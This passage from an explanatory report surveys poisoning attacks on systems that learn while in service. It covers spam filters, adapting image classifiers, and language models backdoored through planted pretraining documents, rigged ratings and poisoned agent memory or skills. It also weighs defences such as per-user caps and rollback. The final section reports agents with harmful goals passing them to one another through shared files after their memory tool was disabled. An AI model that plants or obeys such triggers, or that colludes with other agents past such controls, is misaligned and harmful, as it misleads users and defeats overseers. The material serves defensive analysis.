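A more useful figure is the attacker's share of the evidence about the target. If k planted items and m honest ones bear on it, that share is

k / (k + m)

In the SpamBayes example, it was 67% for the supplier's name, although the planted messages were only 1% of the mail. This is why rare words, new films and little-visited pages were the easiest targets.

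The live cases probably overrepresent noisy attacks, because operators can report only the attacks they notice. All the quiet attacks in the table come from experiments, where the researchers knew where to look. Quiet attacks on live services may be rare, or they may have gone unnoticed.

### A small share of the data can be enough

This lesson also applies to language models whose users share one set of weights, and percentages may understate the risk there. The main evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text taken largely from the public web. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

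Each planted document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase but behaved normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly garbled text. The attack failed with 100 planted documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

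The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or word fragments), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which would have required about 155,000 such documents for the same model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The trigger phrase made the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many planted examples the attack needed.

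Clean text may fail to dilute the poison because it does not contain the trigger phrase, so it gives the model no evidence about what should follow that phrase. Rare words in SpamBayes present a similar problem. If this explanation is right, an attacker who wants to change how a model handles a common subject should need far more data, because honest text about that subject would compete with the poison.

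Anthropic limited its summary of the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. In another experiment, they used a trigger phrase to make a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. That attack needed more planted examples when the researchers put many of them in each batch. They suspected that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of successive updates. If so, a service that learns in a few large updates might be harder to poison than one that learns in many small ones, but they left this for later work.

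Training on users' ratings is closer to learning in service. In the revised version of *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on 100 rigged ratings that favoured false financial news and 10,000 honest ratings of other answers. Given a choice between a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of rigged ratings, not their proportion.

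The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 planted ratings, it still gave its original answers about invented creatures and financial news. With 5,000 planted ratings, half of the training data, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 planted ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggested that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

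These results also suggest that the 5% of preference data that malicious raters had to corrupt in Rando and Tramèr's study may not hold for a larger dataset. According to Souly and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind did not examine how success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. In a dataset of a million ratings, fewer than 50,000 corrupted ones could be enough.

Image classifiers that adapt during use are more like the older systems, since the attacker's share of the data mattered a lot in the tests on TENT. Legitimate images pass through the same averages and weights that the poisoned images alter, so they can counteract the poison. When an update affects only one request, the attacker's share hardly matters, because whoever writes the request may supply all the data.

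### A model that screens its own data can be moved in steps

The backbone monitor, the water-plant monitor and the centroid detector each used the current model to select the training data for the next one. Many test-time adaptation methods also use the current model's predictions as labels. The lesson applies to these methods too, provided their changes to the model last from one batch to the next.

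Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, demonstrated an attack that needs no knowledge of the network's weights and no specially altered pictures. The attacker submits ordinary labelled pictures, then resubmits the ones from a chosen category that the network gets wrong. The network treats its wrong answers as correct and learns to give the same wrong labels to altered copies it makes of the pictures, for example by flipping them or changing their colours. As the boundary between the categories moves, the network misclassifies more pictures from the chosen category, and the attacker can resubmit those too.

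The researchers tested seven adaptation methods over 500 batches. On small pictures in ten categories, the attack raised average error rates by 3 to 14 percentage points, but every method did better than a network that never adapted. With a hundred categories, the increase was 1 to 21 points, and every method did worse than the network that never adapted. On larger photographs, the increase was at most about 7 points.

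Slower updates reduced the damage but did not prevent it, as with the centroid detector. Keeping the weights close to their original values also helped only partly. Hoang and colleagues think that if a network stops predicting a category altogether, the only remedy is to reset the network to its original weights.

A defence against one kind of poisoned image can make another kind more effective. Su and colleagues greatly reduced the damage from poisoned images by requiring consistent predictions on altered copies, such as flipped or recoloured versions. Their attacker had added a carefully calculated pattern to each image, which such changes can disrupt. Hoang and colleagues found that learning from altered copies made their attack work, because their attacker used pictures that the network already misread and the copies gave it more examples of the same mistake.

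Hoang and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker has to keep submitting pictures for a long time. On a busy service, honest users' pictures would probably counteract the attack. But Su and colleagues found that poison concentrated in bursts usually did more harm than poison spread evenly through the stream.

A network that learns from its own predictions can also deteriorate without an attacker. In an earlier paper, *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023), the same three researchers studied this by repeatedly exposing a network to the same sequence of conditions and comparing its errors each time. Gradual decline is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but an operator who assumes the decline is harmless might miss a real attack.

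Language models trained on ratings have a different safeguard, because users can rate only what the model writes. An attacker who wants to reward a false statement must first get the model to write it. With the random choice in Hillel and colleagues' prompts, the attacker can do this at once, without many rounds of training to make the statement gradually more likely. GPT-5 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, and two smaller models did so 47% and 68% of the time.

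*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI models against backdoors, warns that attackers could still change a model's behaviour gradually through user feedback, without access to the company's internal systems. This warning is based on reasoning rather than experimental results.

Gradual poisoning fails if the operator restores the original weights after each request, because the next step has nothing to build on.

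### An average can hide the damage

This lesson carries over almost unchanged. Hillel and colleagues first tested how much a model could learn from planted ratings if an attacker had direct access to the training data. The model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Its score also stayed near 60% after the attack that used only prompts and ratings. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned also behaved normally when the trigger phrase was absent.

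Even a large failure can go unnoticed in an average. If a classifier handles a hundred equally common categories and starts getting every example in one of them wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point.

A further difficulty for operators of adapting classifiers is that they can't calculate the error rate while the service is running, because incoming pictures have no labels. They can still watch how often the network predicts each category, but the trigger attack by Nguyen and Nguyen would probably pass that check. MovieLens could at least compare its predictions with users' later ratings.

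Some damage remains easy to see. An attack that makes a network ignore a whole category also changes how often it predicts the others, and Hoang and colleagues did not try to hide this change. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to its users. Average measures are much more useful for detecting such general changes than for detecting an attack on one fact, one sender or one marked object.

### Limits on each user's influence

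Limits on individual users remain useful for a shared model, but an operator may have to cap the number of examples rather than their share of the data. If a few hundred examples can plant a narrow falsehood, a limit set as a fraction of the data, like the one Bursztein recommended, becomes weaker as the dataset grows. A group restricted to 0.1% of a million ratings could still contribute 1,000, more than the 200 used in most of Hillel and colleagues' tests.

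An absolute limit would be stricter. If each account could contribute only five ratings, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200. A limit for each subject might help more, since a burst of ratings on an obscure topic would stand out. But that limit would slow learning about real news, which produces the same pattern.

According to Bursztein, limits on accounts and internet addresses have the side effect of encouraging attackers to create fake accounts and hijack other people's computers. He considered these limits a major reason for the growth of black markets where attackers buy both.

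When each user has a separate memory, limiting that user's influence on it makes little sense, because the memory exists to learn from that person. It makes more sense to limit the influence of each source. A model might give full weight to the user's own statements but less to a web page or a stranger's e-mail.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines such a rule in an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. This agent stores its memories as text and retrieves the ones that rank highest. The ranking adds a weighted trust score to a weighted measure of similarity to the current question. Untrusted memories have a trust score 0.7 lower than the agent's internal ones, so an untrusted memory ranks higher only if its advantage in similarity exceeds

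margin = 0.7 · (weight of trust) / (weight of similarity)

With the software's original weights, the margin was 0.175, so a planted text that closely matched the user's question could still rank first. The corrected weights raised the margin to 0.544. Since similarity cannot exceed 1, a single internal memory with a similarity above 0.456 now blocks every untrusted one. In a store built from 250 rounds of related conversation, such a memory always existed, and the agent retrieved no untrusted material.

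The stricter setting kept out the poison, but also everything useful the agent had learned from outside. In the Berkeley taxonomy, it replaced an integrity problem with an availability problem. An intermediate weight might do better, but adding relevance and trust scores cannot distinguish a harmful document from a helpful one with the same scores.

Per-user limits become useful again when separate models share what they learn. In a federated system like the one Iftee and colleagues tested, an operator could limit how far any one client's contribution moves the average.

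### Delayed release, fixed tests and rollback

Companies that release a shared model in versions can use all three safeguards, although frequent releases leave less time for them. Cursor's five-hour cycle allows automated tests but little human review. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery, but the company could restore the earlier version.

Backdoors are harder to catch with a fixed test set than spam is. Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger seldom set off the planted behaviour, so an operator who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to discover it by testing similar phrases. To detect a planted fact, the test set would need a question about that fact. A company that already suspects a particular attack can test for it, but no test set can include every phrase or subject an attacker might choose.

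Operators also need to prepare for rollback. Bursztein recommended that they rehearse their response to an attack and have controls to delay or halt processing while they investigate. For a model that changes constantly, they would also need saved copies of the weights and a record of which data each copy had learned from, so that they could restore a version from before the poisoning began, which may be more than a month old.

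An image classifier that adapts after every batch puts each update into use immediately, so its operator cannot delay the release. The operator can run the same test at intervals and restore the original weights if the results get worse, but poisoned data can affect users between tests.

Su and colleagues tested a form of rollback that does not require detecting an attack. At each update, the network reset a random 1% of its weights to their original values. Used alone, this lowered the error rate from 73.9% to 50.7% when the poison made the network uncertain, and from 54.1% to 29.7% when the poison made it confidently wrong. It did not improve results further when combined with confidence thresholds, altered copies and weight averaging.

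When an update happens within one request, the user is waiting for the answer, so the provider cannot delay the update for hours. Rollback, however, becomes automatic. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the standard form of test-time training for language models, in which the provider discards the altered weights after each answer. This protects later requests, but it cannot retract an answer someone has read or an e-mail an agent has sent.

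When a model updates while running, a brief test before it answers is the only part of the usual release process that remains practical. In May 2026, Antonelli and colleagues proposed using private test data to compare a model before and after test-time training, but doubted that this check alone would withstand attackers who adapted to it.

### Short-lived updates and lasting state

An operator who keeps each user's updates separate and discards them after every request removes most of the danger in the older cases. A spammer who marked spam as legitimate would retrain only the spammer's own filter, and a fake profile would change only its own recommendations, so attackers would have little reason to try either. The operator could no longer use what the system learns from one user to help another, which was the purpose of many of these systems, but a model that only needs to adapt to the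 current document does not need to do that.

This protection is weaker when a model reads material that someone other than its user wrote, because an attacker can then influence the user's updates through a web page, a shared document or an e-mail. The attacker has to do all the damage within one request if the model discards what it learned when the request ends, but can wait for a later request if the model keeps any of it.

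*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies this delayed attack on language model agents. The attacker gets hostile content into something the agent retains, and a later, unrelated request from the user activates it. The experiments covered the record of the current session, long-term memory and skills, which are procedures the agent saves for later tasks. Skills were the most vulnerable overall. Agents that usually resisted hostile content within a single request were still vulnerable to the delayed version, so a test that ends with the first request would miss this weakness. Kaspersky's mail model had a similar weakness when the company's researchers planted a future date.

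These agents store text, and their weights need not change, so the results are only indirect evidence about fast weights or test-time training. An operator can read a suspicious note and delete it, whereas a hostile passage absorbed into a matrix of numbers would be much harder to find. But matrix memories fade and get overwritten, which might remove the passage before anyone triggered it. Showing which effect matters more would require experiments on saved fast weights.

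An agent's memory of a user can also reinforce its own mistakes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that repeat or presuppose personal details from a user's stored profile. The user's replies can then strengthen the same profile. This loop resembles that of a filter that learns from its own decisions, although it harms no other user and may involve no attacker.

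Sharing memories between users brings back the old risk more directly. The survey describes an experiment by Mudgal and colleagues in which a memory store shared by invented users returned one user's entries to another. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, as did filtering entries by owner or checking ownership just before the agent used them. These measures stop an agent from retrieving another user's private entries, but they do not check whether a user's own entries are true.

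In systems with many agents, hostile content can also travel from one agent to the next. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of lasting memory in such systems, reports that Men and colleagues found that poison spread more readily when agents shared a memory than when each had its own. It also describes an experiment in which biased judgements stored by some agents affected later ones. The researchers found no safe level of contamination, even assuming ideal consolidation of the memories. With the centroid detector, by contrast, an attacker with a small enough share could not reach a given target on average.

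Separate memories do not guarantee that agents are isolated from each other, either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes another experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through their instructions and then disabled their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. To get the full benefit of short-lived updates, an operator has to control every place where one session can leave material for another, including ordinary folders that people don't usually think of as memory.
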